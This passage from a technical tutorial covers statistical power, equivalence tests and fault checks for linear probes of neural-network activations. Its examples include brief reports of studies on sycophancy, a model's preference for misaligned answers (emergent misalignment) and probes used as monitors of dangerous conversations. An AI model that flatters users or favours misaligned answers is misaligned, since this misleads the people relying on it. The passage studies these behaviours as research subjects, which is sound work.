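A near-chance score from a sparse probe is weaker evidence that a feature is absent than the same score from a full linear probe, because the sparse probe tested only the selected neurons or latents. To learn more, the experimenter has to train a full linear probe on the same examples. If the full probe succeeds, the information is present, and the sparse probe failed because the feature is spread out, because it combines several simpler features, or because the selection method picked the wrong neurons or latents. Raising k, the number selected, in steps helps distinguish these explanations. A jump in the score at k = 3 suggests a handful of relevant neurons, while a slow climb over hundreds suggests a spread-out direction.

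If a sparse probe and a full probe both fail, the sparse one adds little evidence that the signal is absent, but it adds some when labels are scarce, because that is when a sparse probe can succeed where a full one fails. The next table shows a difference-of-means probe with 100 labels, |μ| = 1.5 and 4,096 equally noisy neurons. The total signal is the same in every row.

| Where the signal is | Best 16 neurons by mean difference | All 4,096 neurons |
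|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 88% | 63% |
| 16 neurons, equally | 86% | 63% |
| A random direction | 53% | 63% |

When one neuron is dedicated to the feature, a probe limited to a few neurons can have an even larger advantage over the full probe. With 20 labels, a probe that keeps only the top neuron finds the right one about 99 times in 100 and is then 93 percent accurate, compared with 56 percent for the full probe. With 10 labels, the single-neuron probe picks a wrong neuron about one time in six.

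A sparse probe is worth trying on little data when there is some reason to expect that a few neurons carry the signal, for example because a related concept has a dedicated neuron in the same layer. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this is usually not the case, even with latents in place of neurons. When positives are scarce, it is safer to fix one or two values of k in advance, as with penalties, and to report the sparse and full probes' scores side by side.

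## How much can a score near chance rule out?

A spam probe's AUC of 0.53 is evidence against a signal only if the experiment would usually have given a higher score if the signal were present. An experimenter can work this out before collecting any labels, usually by calculating the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect the experiment would detect with a stated power.

### What a test set can detect

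Take a probe whose weights are already fixed and a test set of n examples, half from each class. If the probe is guessing, its accuracy has a standard error of 0.5/√n. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects chance when the accuracy is more than 1.645 standard errors above 0.5. To clear that threshold 80 percent of the time, the probe's true accuracy p has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above it. This gives

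n = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

Detecting 55 percent accuracy takes about 620 test examples. With 100 examples, the test reliably detects only accuracies of about 62 percent or more. A two-sided test uses a critical value of 1.96 instead of 1.645 and needs about 27 percent more examples.

For AUC, suppose the scores have nothing to do with the labels. Every ordering of the n₁ positives and n₀ negatives is then equally likely, and counting the orderings gives

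SE = √( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀) )

If a probe scores at chance and no two scores tie, the standard error (SE) of its AUC is exactly √((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀)), where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. The SE is 0.058 for 50 positives and 50 negatives, but 0.092 for 10 positives and 990 negatives, so the second test set is much less informative despite being ten times larger. Adding more negatives to it hardly helps, because the SE cannot fall below 1/√(12n₁), which is 0.091 for 10 positives. The minimum AUC detectable with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test is about 0.5 + 2.49 × SE.

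| Test examples | Accuracy, equal classes | AUC, equal classes | AUC, 10% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 59% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 5,000 | 52% | 0.52 | 0.53 |

AUC makes better use of the examples than accuracy does. In the two-cloud model, a probe that is 55 percent accurate has an AUC of 0.57, and about 415 examples are enough to distinguish that AUC from chance.

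Real activations seem to follow these formulas closely. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether someone had altered a language model's activations, and tested them on 48 held-out examples. Ferrara then shuffled the labels and refitted each probe 200 times. The shuffled accuracies had standard deviations of 7.3 and 7.5 percentage points on the two models, close to the formula's 7.2. One shuffled probe in twenty reached 62.5 percent, so a real probe with that score would have been no evidence of a signal. The real probes scored 95.8 and 75.0 percent.

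Testing many layers makes detection harder. A researcher who tests 32 layers at the 5 percent significance level will probably get at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of tests, so each layer needs about 2.3 times as many test examples for the same power.

### Zhu and colleagues on comparing probes

Many probing studies compare two probes rather than one probe with chance, for example to test whether verb tense is easier to read from one network than from another. Zhu and colleagues wrote the main paper on how much data this comparison takes. They suggest starting with a small pilot study, and they give a formula that turns its result into a recommended training size. They also provide a separate simulation that estimates power.

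The simulation uses McNemar's test, which compares two probes using only the examples that exactly one of them gets right. The simulation repeatedly draws test examples, applies the test to each draw, and takes the share of significant results as the power. Zhu and colleagues trained five probes from different random seeds at each dataset size. The table gives the test sets that reached a power of 0.8.

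| Comparison | Property | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a version damaged by training on scrambled text | Swapped words | 256 |
| GloVe word vectors, with and without noise of variance 0.1 | Tense | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) |
| GloVe, with and without noise of variance 0.03 | Tense | Up to 16,384 |
| Logistic regression and a small neural network, both on BERT | Swapped words | More than 16,384 |

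These numbers describe whole datasets, with four training examples for every test example. The 4,096 test examples for BERT and GloVe came with 16,384 training examples, so some of the extra power may come from better-trained probes.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* gives a formula that makes the pattern easier to understand. This 2026 audit of video question answering puts the minimum detectable difference for McNemar's test at

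2.80 × √(share of examples on which the two disagree / n)

Suppose the BERT and GloVe probes disagreed on 20 percent of examples, which is a guess. The minimum detectable difference would then be 3.9 points with 1,024 test examples and 2.0 points with 4,096. The real difference, as estimated from the largest dataset, was 3.2 points, which would explain why only the larger test set was enough to detect it. Detecting a difference of the same size takes fewer examples when the two probes seldom disagree.

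The formula for the recommended training size is much less reliable. It comes from a textbook bound for a finite set of F classifiers. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the classifier that does best on n training examples is within

√( 2 log(2F/δ) / n )

of the best accuracy that any classifier in the set can achieve. A linear probe on D dimensions has D + 1 weights, and a computer stores each in 32 bits. Zhu and colleagues count 2³² × (D + 1) possible classifiers. But each weight can take any of its 2³² values whatever the others are, so the possibilities multiply. Two weights allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, and D + 1 weights allow 2^(32(D+1)).

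For D = 4,096, 65,536 training examples and δ = 10⁻⁸, the paper reports that the accuracy is within 0.039 of the best possible. With the correct count, the bound is 1.67, which guarantees nothing because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. Getting the bound down to 0.05 would take about 73 million examples instead of the 40,000 in the paper.

The recommended sizes are also unstable. Zhu and colleagues set the bound equal to half the accuracy difference in the pilot study. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the recommended size is then about 384 divided by the square of that difference, expressed as a fraction, so a little noise in a small difference changes the recommendation greatly. For BERT and GloVe, the measured difference ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points across five pilot sizes, and the recommended training set ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million examples. In the simulation, 16,384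 had been enough. Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability to some poorly fitted probes.

The miscount doesn't affect the simulated power results, because they don't depend on the bound. The results also show that the recommended sizes were far larger than necessary, which is why those sizes always had enough power in the experiments.

Zhu and colleagues could not separate logistic regression from the small neural network with 16,384 test examples, and concluded that the comparison "collapses", their term for two configurations that are really the same. This inference goes beyond even what the simulation supports. Failing to detect a difference does not establish that the two are the same. Establishing that would require a test that can show the difference to be small.

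### Why a large test set is not enough

The calculation that gave 620 examples assumes the probe is already trained. It gives the probability of detecting that this particular probe beats chance. The experimenter wants the probability of detecting a signal in the activations, which also depends on whether the probe learns that signal.

In the two-cloud model with |μ| = 0.5 and 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, the best linear probe is 69 percent accurate, and a test with 620 examples would almost always distinguish it from chance. But a difference-of-means probe trained on 100 labels is only 51.6 percent accurate, and the same test would distinguish it from chance about 19 percent of the time, which is the power of the whole experiment.

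The next table gives the weakest signal that such an experiment detects with 80 percent power. Signal strength is the AUC that the best linear probe would reach with unlimited labels. The test classes are equal in size.

| Training labels | 4,096 dimensions, 200 test examples | 4,096 dimensions, 2,000 test examples | 220 dimensions, 200 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
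| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

With 4,096 dimensions, 100 training labels and 200 test examples, the experiment would fail almost half the time to detect a signal that supports an AUC of 0.90. Someone who considered only the test set would have concluded that a score near chance rules out an AUC above 0.60.

For a weak signal, a probe's margin over chance grows with the square root of the number of training labels, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. Power therefore depends on the product of these two numbers, so ten times as many test examples help about as much as ten times as many training labels. If the aim is only to detect a weak signal, an equal split between training and testing is best, and the usual 80/20 split lowers the expected test statistic by a fifth. Five-fold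 cross-validation does better than either, because every example is used for testing and each probe still trains on 80 percent of the data. It more than doubles the statistic of a single 80/20 split, although some of this gain is lost because the folds are not independent.

### Simulating the whole experiment

The two-cloud formulas describe one simple probe on idealized data. To measure power in a real experiment, with its own penalty search, optimiser and activations, the experimenter can plant a signal of known strength and count how often the probe detects it.

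1. Collect real activations from the layer in question. They need no human labels. Give each a random label y of +1 or −1, in the same proportions as in the planned experiment. If several activations come from one prompt and would share a label in the real data, give them the same random label.
2. Choose a direction u and a strength a, and replace each activation h with h + (a/2)yu. This moves the two classes apart by a along u.
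3. Draw training, validation and test sets of the planned sizes.
4. Run the complete procedure, including standardization, the choice of penalty, any choice of layer, and the final significance test. Record whether the test rejects chance.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several hundred times with fresh labels, samples and seeds. The share of rejections is the power at strength a.
6. Do this for a range of strengths, including zero, and plot the detection rate against strength.

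The experiment's minimum detectable effect is the strength at which the detection rate reaches 80 percent. At zero strength, the detection rate should equal the false alarm rate, 5 percent. If it is higher, the significance test is faulty. With 200 repetitions, a detection rate of 80 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The shift size *a* is hard to interpret by itself, because a shift that is large along a direction where activations vary little can be negligible along an outlier dimension. It is better to report the AUC that a probe reaches with practically unlimited data. Since the labels are artificial, the experimenter can measure this AUC directly by planting the signal in a hundred thousand activations.

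Detection also depends on the signal's direction, because a penalized probe may easily find a signal along a high-variance direction but miss an equally readable one along a low-variance direction. A random direction is a reasonable start, but one taken from a related concept in the same layer is probably more realistic. If the curves for several directions differ, the least favourable curve gives the safest estimate of what the experiment could detect.

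*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to a different kind of experiment. It computes power by running simulated data through the exact estimator and test used in its main analysis. For one set of effects, power stayed below 80 percent across the simulated range, so the paper gives no minimum detectable effect for them.

The closest published example for probes is *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026). They wanted to know when a failed probe for gender, race, religion or age is evidence about a language model. They diluted a real signal instead of adding an artificial vector. A share α of the sentences mentioned the attribute, as in "man" or "woman", and the rest were neutral sentences with random labels.

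If the neutral activations lie midway between the two classes, the best possible AUC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where s is the distance between the class centres in standard deviations (2|μ| in the two-cloud model). The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences mention the attribute, only one does, and neither does. When s is large, the first two probabilities are close to 1, and the formula becomes 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2.

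Hai and Li tested six models on all four attributes. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, all 24 probes had an AUC of 1.000. When only 30 percent did, in samples of 300, the AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the predicted ceiling of about 0.755. In both cases, each model had the same information about the sentences that mentioned the attribute.

Hai and Li then varied α, the share of sentences that mention the attribute, from 1 to 100 percent and the sample from 100 to 1,000 sentences, and plotted the detection rates. With 300 sentences, even an ideal probe detects the signal only half the time when α is 5 or 6 percent. On artificial data with a known signal, trained probes needed an α 2 to 2.5 times as high as an ideal probe did, because they had to learn the direction. A calculation based on the test set alone leaves this out. The plots are coarse, because each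 point rests on eight runs, but Hai and Li sensibly conclude that a null result below the detection boundary should be called "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

### Prompts, seeds and folds

All the formulas for standard errors assume independent test examples. Suppose a test set has 1,000 activations, but they are ten tokens from each of 100 emails. If m examples share a source and a label, and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n of them are worth about

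n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 activations are worth about 180, and the minimum detectable accuracy rises from 54 to 59 percent. The remedy is to treat the email as the unit throughout. All its tokens go into the same split, a bootstrap draws whole emails, and a shuffling test shuffles the labels of whole emails.

Repeating a probe with new random seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hai and Li ran five-fold cross-validation with five seeds, each of which split the same examples into folds differently. They checked their significance test by running the procedure on pure noise. When they treated the five results as independent, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent raised false alarms 22 to 32 percent of the time. Treating them as a single result still gave 7 to 11 percent, because the folds share training data. This sharing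 made the scores on noise vary 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula for a fixed probe predicts. Hai and Li therefore multiplied the standard error by 1.4, which lowered the false alarm rate to between 2 and 4 percent. When a sample contained duplicate sentences, however, the rate was 12 percent even with this correction.

Close agreement between seeds can also give false confidence in a null result. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict a language model's errors beyond what its output confidence reveals. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has 896 dimensions, the probes stayed near the detection floor with fewer than 450 training tokens per dimension (about 400,000 in total), but showed a clear signal above 600 per dimension. The low scores varied little between seeds, so their confidence intervals were narrow and the null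 result looked precise. Comparing seeds shows how much the score depends on the optimiser's random choices, but not what the probe would have learned from more data. More data also meant more optimiser steps, since every probe made 20 passes through its training set, so the weak probes may have been undertrained as well as short of examples.

Overlapping folds need a correction whenever the spread between folds is used to calculate a standard error. With five folds, any two training sets have three quarters of their examples in common. The naive variance of the average score is S²/J, where S² is the variance between the J scores. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed replacing it with

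S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)

For five-fold cross-validation, the factor in brackets is 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 instead of 0.2, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large. If the five folds give AUCs of 0.56, 0.49, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.54, the average is 0.54 and S is 0.034. The naive standard error is 0.015, which gives t = 2.6 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The corrected standard error is 0.023, which gives t = 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.08. The correction is an approximation that assumes the correlation between scores equals the share of the data held out for testing, and it was designed for repeated random splits. Johny and Sankoorikal used it for the overlapping patient groups in their EEG audit.

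When a claim concerns a way of training networks rather than one particular network, the independent unit is the training run. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) divides the variance of a run's AUC into a part due to the test examples and a part due to the run itself. A larger test set reduces only the first part. In the paper's simulations, when runs differed substantially, nominal 95 percent intervals computed by resampling only the test examples contained the true difference between methods about 53 percent of the time, however many runs there were. By the same reasoning, a researcher who probes a single trained network cannot tell how much the score would change if the network were trained again.

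### How to show that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis of no effect, so it can never support that hypothesis. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and checks whether the data contradict it. The standard version, which Schuirmann introduced in 1987 for comparing generic drugs with the originals, uses two one-sided tests. For a probe with a margin of 0.05, one test must reject an AUC of 0.55 or more and the other must reject an AUC of 0.45 or less. Knopov and Shvai prove that, at the 5 percent level, both tests reject exactly when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin.

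For the spam probe with an AUC of 0.53 on 50 spam and 50 ordinary emails, the 90 percent interval is 0.53 ± 1.645 × 0.058, or 0.43 to 0.63. The interval includes 0.5, so the signal is not significant. It also extends well beyond 0.55, so the result does not show that any signal is negligible.

The table shows what happens when the same margin is applied to an AUC of 0.51 in larger test sets.

| Test examples per class | 90% interval | Within 0.45–0.55? |
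|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 to 0.61 | No |
| 200 | 0.46 to 0.56 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.49 to 0.53 | Yes |

These intervals use the standard error for a probe at chance, which is accurate enough this close to 0.5. For scores further away, DeLong's method or a bootstrap is better.

If the true AUC is exactly 0.5, an equivalence test with margin δ has 80 percent power when the standard error is at most δ/2.93. With a margin of 0.05, this takes about 1,140 test examples split equally between the two classes, compared with about 825 to detect an AUC of 0.55. Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples required. If only 1 percent of examples are positive, a margin of 0.05 takes about 29,000 examples, including nearly 290 positives.

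Training runs are usually much scarcer than test examples. Knopov and Shvai revisit a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The average AUCs differed by less than 0.006, but the equivalence test at a margin of 0.01 failed (p = 0.33). They calculate that even if the methods were identical, the test had only about a 3 percent chance of passing with two runs per method, and 80 percent power would have required 12 runs per method. That estimate of 12 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 3,542, because it relies on a variance estimated from only four runs.

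### Choosing the margin

The margin has to come from outside the data. For a monitor that has to catch dangerous conversations, it could be the smallest AUC at which anyone would use the probe. For a scientific question, it could be the AUC that a trivial cue such as text length achieves, since a weaker signal would be hard to interpret. Knopov and Shvai justify their margin of 0.01 by arguing that a smaller improvement would not have been worth the effort of adopting the new training method. They admit that the original study should have set the margin before the analysis, not during it. The EEG audit's margin of 3 points was an analysis threshold that had not been clinically validated, and smaller margins would have supported fewer of the audit's equivalence claims.

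*Bias at the Borderline*, a 2026 study of peer review, explains that a minimum detectable effect describes an experiment's design, and that only the observed confidence interval shows which effects the data have excluded. Researchers sometimes calculate the minimum detectable effect after the experiment and wrongly present it as the largest effect that could still exist. If an experiment with a minimum detectable AUC of 0.55 has an observed AUC of 0.54, a true AUC of 0.56 is still plausible. Calculating power for the observed effect is also a mistake, because the result only restates the p-value.

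Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data would have passed, instead of using a fixed one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a 2026 paper on automated grading, does this but calls the results exclusion bounds rather than demonstrations of equivalence, since nobody decided in advance that effects of that size were negligible. It treats one of its bounds, ±0.427, as inconclusive. This caution seems right, because every dataset has a smallest passing margin, so having one doesn't demonstrate equivalence. An exclusion bound is still useful to readers with different margins in mind.

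### Equivalence tests in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* studies a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to its user. In a test of one model on 196 questions, an effect of position was within a preset margin of 4.5 points, which the paper calls a confirmed null. In a multiple-choice version with fewer questions, the bound was 15.2 points, and the paper calls the result unresolved. An ordinary significance test could have made the two results look alike.

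In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether removing a direction from the weights of a 14-billion-parameter language model would reduce its preference for misaligned answers more than its ability to portray bad characters. (Nadaf's "probes" are test prompts, not classifiers.) The minimum detectable effect was 0.335 standard deviations, and the 95 percent interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, inside a preset band of ±0.4. This seemed to show that any selective effect was small. However, the confirmed null only just passed, with a p-value of 0.0415, so a slightly wider standard error would have changed the verdict.

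But the 195 rows behind the main measurement came from only 75 prompts, each with two or three alternative answers. When Nadaf recalculated with the prompt as the unit, the interval extended beyond the band and the minimum detectable effect rose above 0.4. The conclusion changed from evidence of a small effect to a failure to detect one, and Nadaf reports this weaker conclusion. A claim of equivalence can easily depend on counting related rows as independent, as it did here.

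Ferrara obtained a far tighter bound. Ferrara asked eight language models whether someone had just altered their activations. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs on two models, the answers had an AUC of about 0.5007. Ferrara reports that the tightest margin the data support at the 5 percent level is 0.11 percentage points, so the AUC is below about 0.501. This margin is the estimate's distance from 0.5 plus 1.645 standard errors, which come from a bootstrap that keeps related runs together.

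This precision covers sampling error only. Ferrara left out pairs that contained unreadable answers. Counting those answers as "no change detected" moves the estimate of d′, another measure of discrimination, from +0.004 to −0.122. Under the usual bell-curve model, that would correspond to an AUC of about 0.47. A reasonable change in scoring shifts the result by roughly thirty times the reported margin. Ferrara discusses this sensitivity and treats the estimate as negligible under the original scoring, but the bound's reliability depends on whether it was right to drop the unreadable answers.

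The study also shows the main limit of equivalence tests, which is that a tight bound on one method of reading information does not limit what another method can read. The models' answers carried almost no information about the alteration, yet linear probes decoded it from the activations of the same two models with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy. Likewise, an equivalence test on a probe bounds only the score of that probe, with its particular training set, penalty and optimiser.

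A planted-signal simulation can turn a bound on the probe's score into a bound on the signal's strength, provided the real signal resembles the planted one. In the last row of the table of intervals, 2,000 test examples put the AUC between 0.49 and 0.53. If the probe is a difference of means trained on 1,000 labels, and all 4,096 dimensions are equally noisy, a probe that scores 0.53 could reach about 0.68 with unlimited labels. The experiment therefore shows that the trained probe is nearly useless, but the activations could still hold a linear signal strong enough to give an AUC of about 0.68. The experiment also places no limit on information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

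## How can a failed probe be told from an absent signal?

A probe's low score is evidence about the network only if the experimenter has ruled out faults in the experiment. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) took unusual care to check for such faults after a probe failed on Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google language model. Sion wanted to know whether a model that chooses between two routes also holds information about the route it rejects. Each prompt described a small graph in which moves A and B led through named states to rewards, and the model answered with one letter. The probe had to use the activation just before the answer to identify which of six named states was two steps along the rejected route.

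The probe got both prompts right in 2.0 percent of 293 pairs of related prompts, where guessing would give 2.8 percent. A classifier that used only seven features of the prompt's text and the model's choice got both right in 19.5 percent. Sion later found that the same kind of probe could not reliably identify even the names that the prompt attached directly to the chosen move, so its failure on the rejected route was not evidence about the network.

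The checks below start with the faults that would make every later result meaningless.

### 1. Check what the probe reads

Saved activations should reproduce the network's output. Sion recomputed the model's output scores from the saved final-layer activations, and required that each score be within 0.25 of the original and that the choice between A and B stay the same. Sion also ran 20 prompts twice and required the activations to match bit for bit. The two runs will differ if dropout is still on, as it was in the EEG code that Johny and Sankoorikal audited.

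The rebuilt scores only confirm that the final layer's activations were saved correctly. For a middle layer, the experimenter can put the saved activation back into the network at that layer and check whether the output stays the same. Printing a few examples with their labels and the token at which the probe reads also helps, because labels shifted by one row can make a signal look absent when it is present.

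### 2. Fit the training set

When its inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear probe with almost no regularization should fit even random training labels perfectly, so a perfect training fit means very little. An imperfect fit suggests that training stopped before converging, the learning rate was bad, or identical examples had different labels.

A strong penalty or a restricted probe can also keep the training score low, so the experimenter should repeat the fit with the penalty almost off. In Sion's development data, the probe was right on only 7 percent of its training pairs, while the text features reached 27 percent. Sion had deliberately restricted the probe and stopped its training after five passes, but a training score this low was already a sign that the probe might be at fault.

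### 3. Compare three probes

The three probes should be a difference of means, a ridge probe with a tuned penalty, and a small nonlinear network, all trained and tested on the same data splits.

- If the difference of means does best, the other two are probably overfitting or badly trained, because it has no optimiser and no penalty to go wrong.
- If the ridge probe does best, the likely reason is noise shared between dimensions, or a few outlier dimensions that swamp the class averages.
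- If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the activations carry the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot read, or the nonlinear probe has learned to work out the answer for itself.

Linear probes failed to read the black-or-white label in Othello-GPT, which was in effect an exclusive or (XOR) of two features, true when exactly one of them is true. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) discusses why language models nevertheless seem to make many XORs linearly readable. N features have roughly 2^N such combinations, too many for each to have its own direction. A linear probe that succeeds on one XOR may therefore fail on another.

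Using three probes also gives three chances of a good score by luck. The experimenter should either name the main probe in advance or use a significance test that accounts for picking the best of the three.

### 4. Run a positive control

A positive control tests the same procedure on a signal known to be present. The experimenter takes a concept that a well-trained probe reads easily from the same layer, cuts its data to match the target concept's number of labels and share of positives, and reruns the whole procedure, including the search for a regularization penalty. Repeating this on a hundred random subsets shows how often the procedure detects the known signal. If it usually misses the signal, a null result on the target concept is uninterpretable.

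Sion used positive controls in a redesigned experiment. Each branch split into a path to a reward and a dead end, and the probe had to tell which of two states on the rejected branch led to the reward. It scored 0.479, where chance is 0.50. As a control, the probe had to pick the first state on the *chosen* route from twelve options. Its accuracy on this control was 0.399, below the 0.80 Sion had required, so the null result counted as inconclusive.

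The layer was part of the problem, because Sion had selected layer 56 using scores that were practically at chance. At layer 40, the control's score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training prompts to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. With a larger dataset it reached 0.886, and a second control, on the chosen route's continuation, scored 0.756.

On the rejected route, the probe still scored only 0.521, with an interval from 0.480 to 0.557. This null result is much better evidence than the earlier one, although the two scores are close. Sion still calls it exploratory and decided against a final test on 600 new groups of prompts. That test would have had a power of only about 0.35 if the true accuracy were 0.52.

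### 5. Find the ceiling

A probe can learn its training data well and still fail because the test data are different. To check for this, the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on the evaluation data, using cross-validation. If this score, the ceiling, is high and the score from the original training set is low, the training data are at fault, as in Checkervarty's study, where the ceilings were about 0.98. If both scores are near chance, different training data are unlikely to help unless there are also more of them. When the evaluation set is small, the ceiling is only a lower bound on what a probe could score with more data. Checkervarty's harmful-reply probes, for example, were still improving at the largest size available.

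### 6. Shuffle the labels

Chance is 50 percent for two equal classes only on average. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide to psychiatric brain imaging, cites experiments by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70 percent on small datasets with meaningless labels. The experimenter can measure the spread for the actual procedure by shuffling the labels, rerunning everything, and repeating this many times. The p-value is

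p = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + all shuffles)

A permutation test must repeat every choice that used the labels, including the choice of layer, after each shuffle. Each shuffle must also keep labels from the same group together.

A plausible estimate of the chance level can be badly wrong. In Sion's redesigned experiment, the correct answer switched between the two prompts in a pair. Sion first assumed that a guessing probe would get both right a quarter of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two prompts, and assigns them at random, gets both right half the time. In simulations of such a probe, the original test raised a false alarm every time. Before collecting the data, Sion replaced it with a test on single prompts, which kept false alarms to about 2 percent.

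Shuffling labels does not remove a confound (an unwanted variable related to the label). The US National Institute of Mental Health notes in its training slides that a permutation test corrects for a confound only if the shuffles model it accurately. If all the spam emails are short, freely shuffling the labels breaks their connection with length, so a probe that reads only length will still look significant.

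### 7. Compare with a random network and with the text

A randomly initialised copy of the trained network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input, so a probe can often read simple properties from them. If the probe succeeds on the random copy and fails on the trained network, the labels and the number of examples were adequate. Either training has made the property harder to read, or the probe fits the trained network's activations badly. In the EEG audit, a better fit closed most of the gap between the two networks. If the probe fails on both, the comparison gives no information about the trained network.

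A classifier that sees only the text, such as one based on word counts, is an even easier check. When it beats the probe, as it did in Sion's first experiment, the text contains information about the label that the probe failed to use. The experimenter should suspect the probe before concluding that the network discarded that information.

### 8. Ask whether the network behaves as if it knows

Sion probed only models that could do the task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose the right route on 9 of 16 easy graphs, and two models with 32 billion parameters did little better. Gemma chose it on all 60 easy graphs and 48 of 60 harder ones.

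Correct behaviour shows that the network can compute something sufficient for its answer, but the information may appear only at a later layer or another token, or only when the prompt requires it. A model can also choose the right route without computing where the other route leads. Wrong answers are weaker evidence, since a network may hold information that doesn't show in them. The models in Ferrara's experiment could not report changes to their own activations, although linear probes detected them.

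### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect training score, chance test score | Too few labels | Positive control of the same size; learning curve |
| Poor training score with more dimensions than examples | Unfinished fit, excessive penalty or conflicting labels | Standardize, turn the penalty almost off, train to convergence |
| High accuracy, AUC near 0.5 | The probe always picks the larger class | Compare accuracy with that class's share; count the positives |
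| Good AUC, accuracy no better than the larger class's share | Misplaced threshold | Choose the threshold on validation data |
| Full probe succeeds, sparse probe fails | Signal spread over many neurons, or badly chosen neurons | Raise k in steps; try another ranking |
| Nonlinear probe succeeds, linear probe fails | Nonlinear form, or a probe that learns the task itself | Same nonlinear probe on random labels |
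| Good score within the evaluation data, poor score from other training data | Training data of the wrong kind | Add examples of the missing kind |
| Same input gives different activations | Dropout left on | Switch to evaluation mode and run again |
| Target and positive control both fail | Faulty or underpowered procedure | Repair or enlarge it until the control passes |
| Score far below chance | Dependent splits or a reversed correlation | Shuffled labels; a fresh, independent test set |
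| Controls pass, target stays at chance | No signal as readable as the controls | Planted-signal simulation and equivalence test |

### Scores below chance

On a small test set, an AUC of 0.35 is often due to luck rather than a probe that reads backwards. Neuroscientists have long dealt with such scores, because brain scans give them few examples and thousands of measurements for each. Etzel (2013), in *below-chance accuracy*, gives a rule of thumb for studies with at least a dozen people: scores of 0.45 for one or two people are no great concern if the others exceed 0.6, but a mixture of 0.2s and 0.9s is.

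Some scores fall below chance because of how cross-validation divides the data. For example, suppose a classifier ignores the email and predicts the more common class in its training set, and the data contains ten spam and ten ordinary emails. Holding out one spam email leaves nine spam and ten ordinary, so the classifier wrongly predicts "ordinary." Holding out an ordinary email makes it wrongly predict "spam." If each email is held out in turn, its accuracy is zero.

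Logistic regression has a milder form of this problem because of its constant b. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, trained ridge-penalized logistic regressions on random data, held out one example at a time, and pooled the scores to calculate a single AUC. The AUC averaged 0.23 instead of 0.5. Holding out a positive example lowers the share of positives in training, which lowers b and therefore that example's score. The effect is greatest when the signal is weak and the scores barely vary, as with a heavily penalized probe, so it can also bias the choice of penalty towards weaker ones.

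The bias disappears if every fold has exactly the same mix of classes. When 20 percent of the emails were positive, each fold of five could hold one positive, and the average AUC returned to 0.50. At 10 percent, some folds had no positive, and the average stayed below 0.45. Austin and colleagues instead remove one random training example from the class opposite to that of the held-out example, which keeps the training mix constant. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. Another remedy is to calculate the AUC within each fold and average the results, since all the scores in a fold share the same b.

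Even with equal class counts, the training and test parts depend on each other in a second way. Suppose the two classes have the same average over the whole dataset, and the experimenter holds out a third of it. If spam scores 0.1 higher than ordinary mail in the training part, it has to score 0.2 lower in the test part for the averages to cancel. *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (Etzel, 2016) shows one such fold, with 12 examples per class and a tiny true difference. The test averages lie on the wrong sides of the boundary, and the classifier gets one example in eight right.

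Jamalabadi, Gais and colleagues (2016), whose paper Etzel was explaining, found that with small samples and weak effects, the most common accuracies lie above chance, but a long tail extends far below it. They therefore recommend reporting p-values from shuffled labels.

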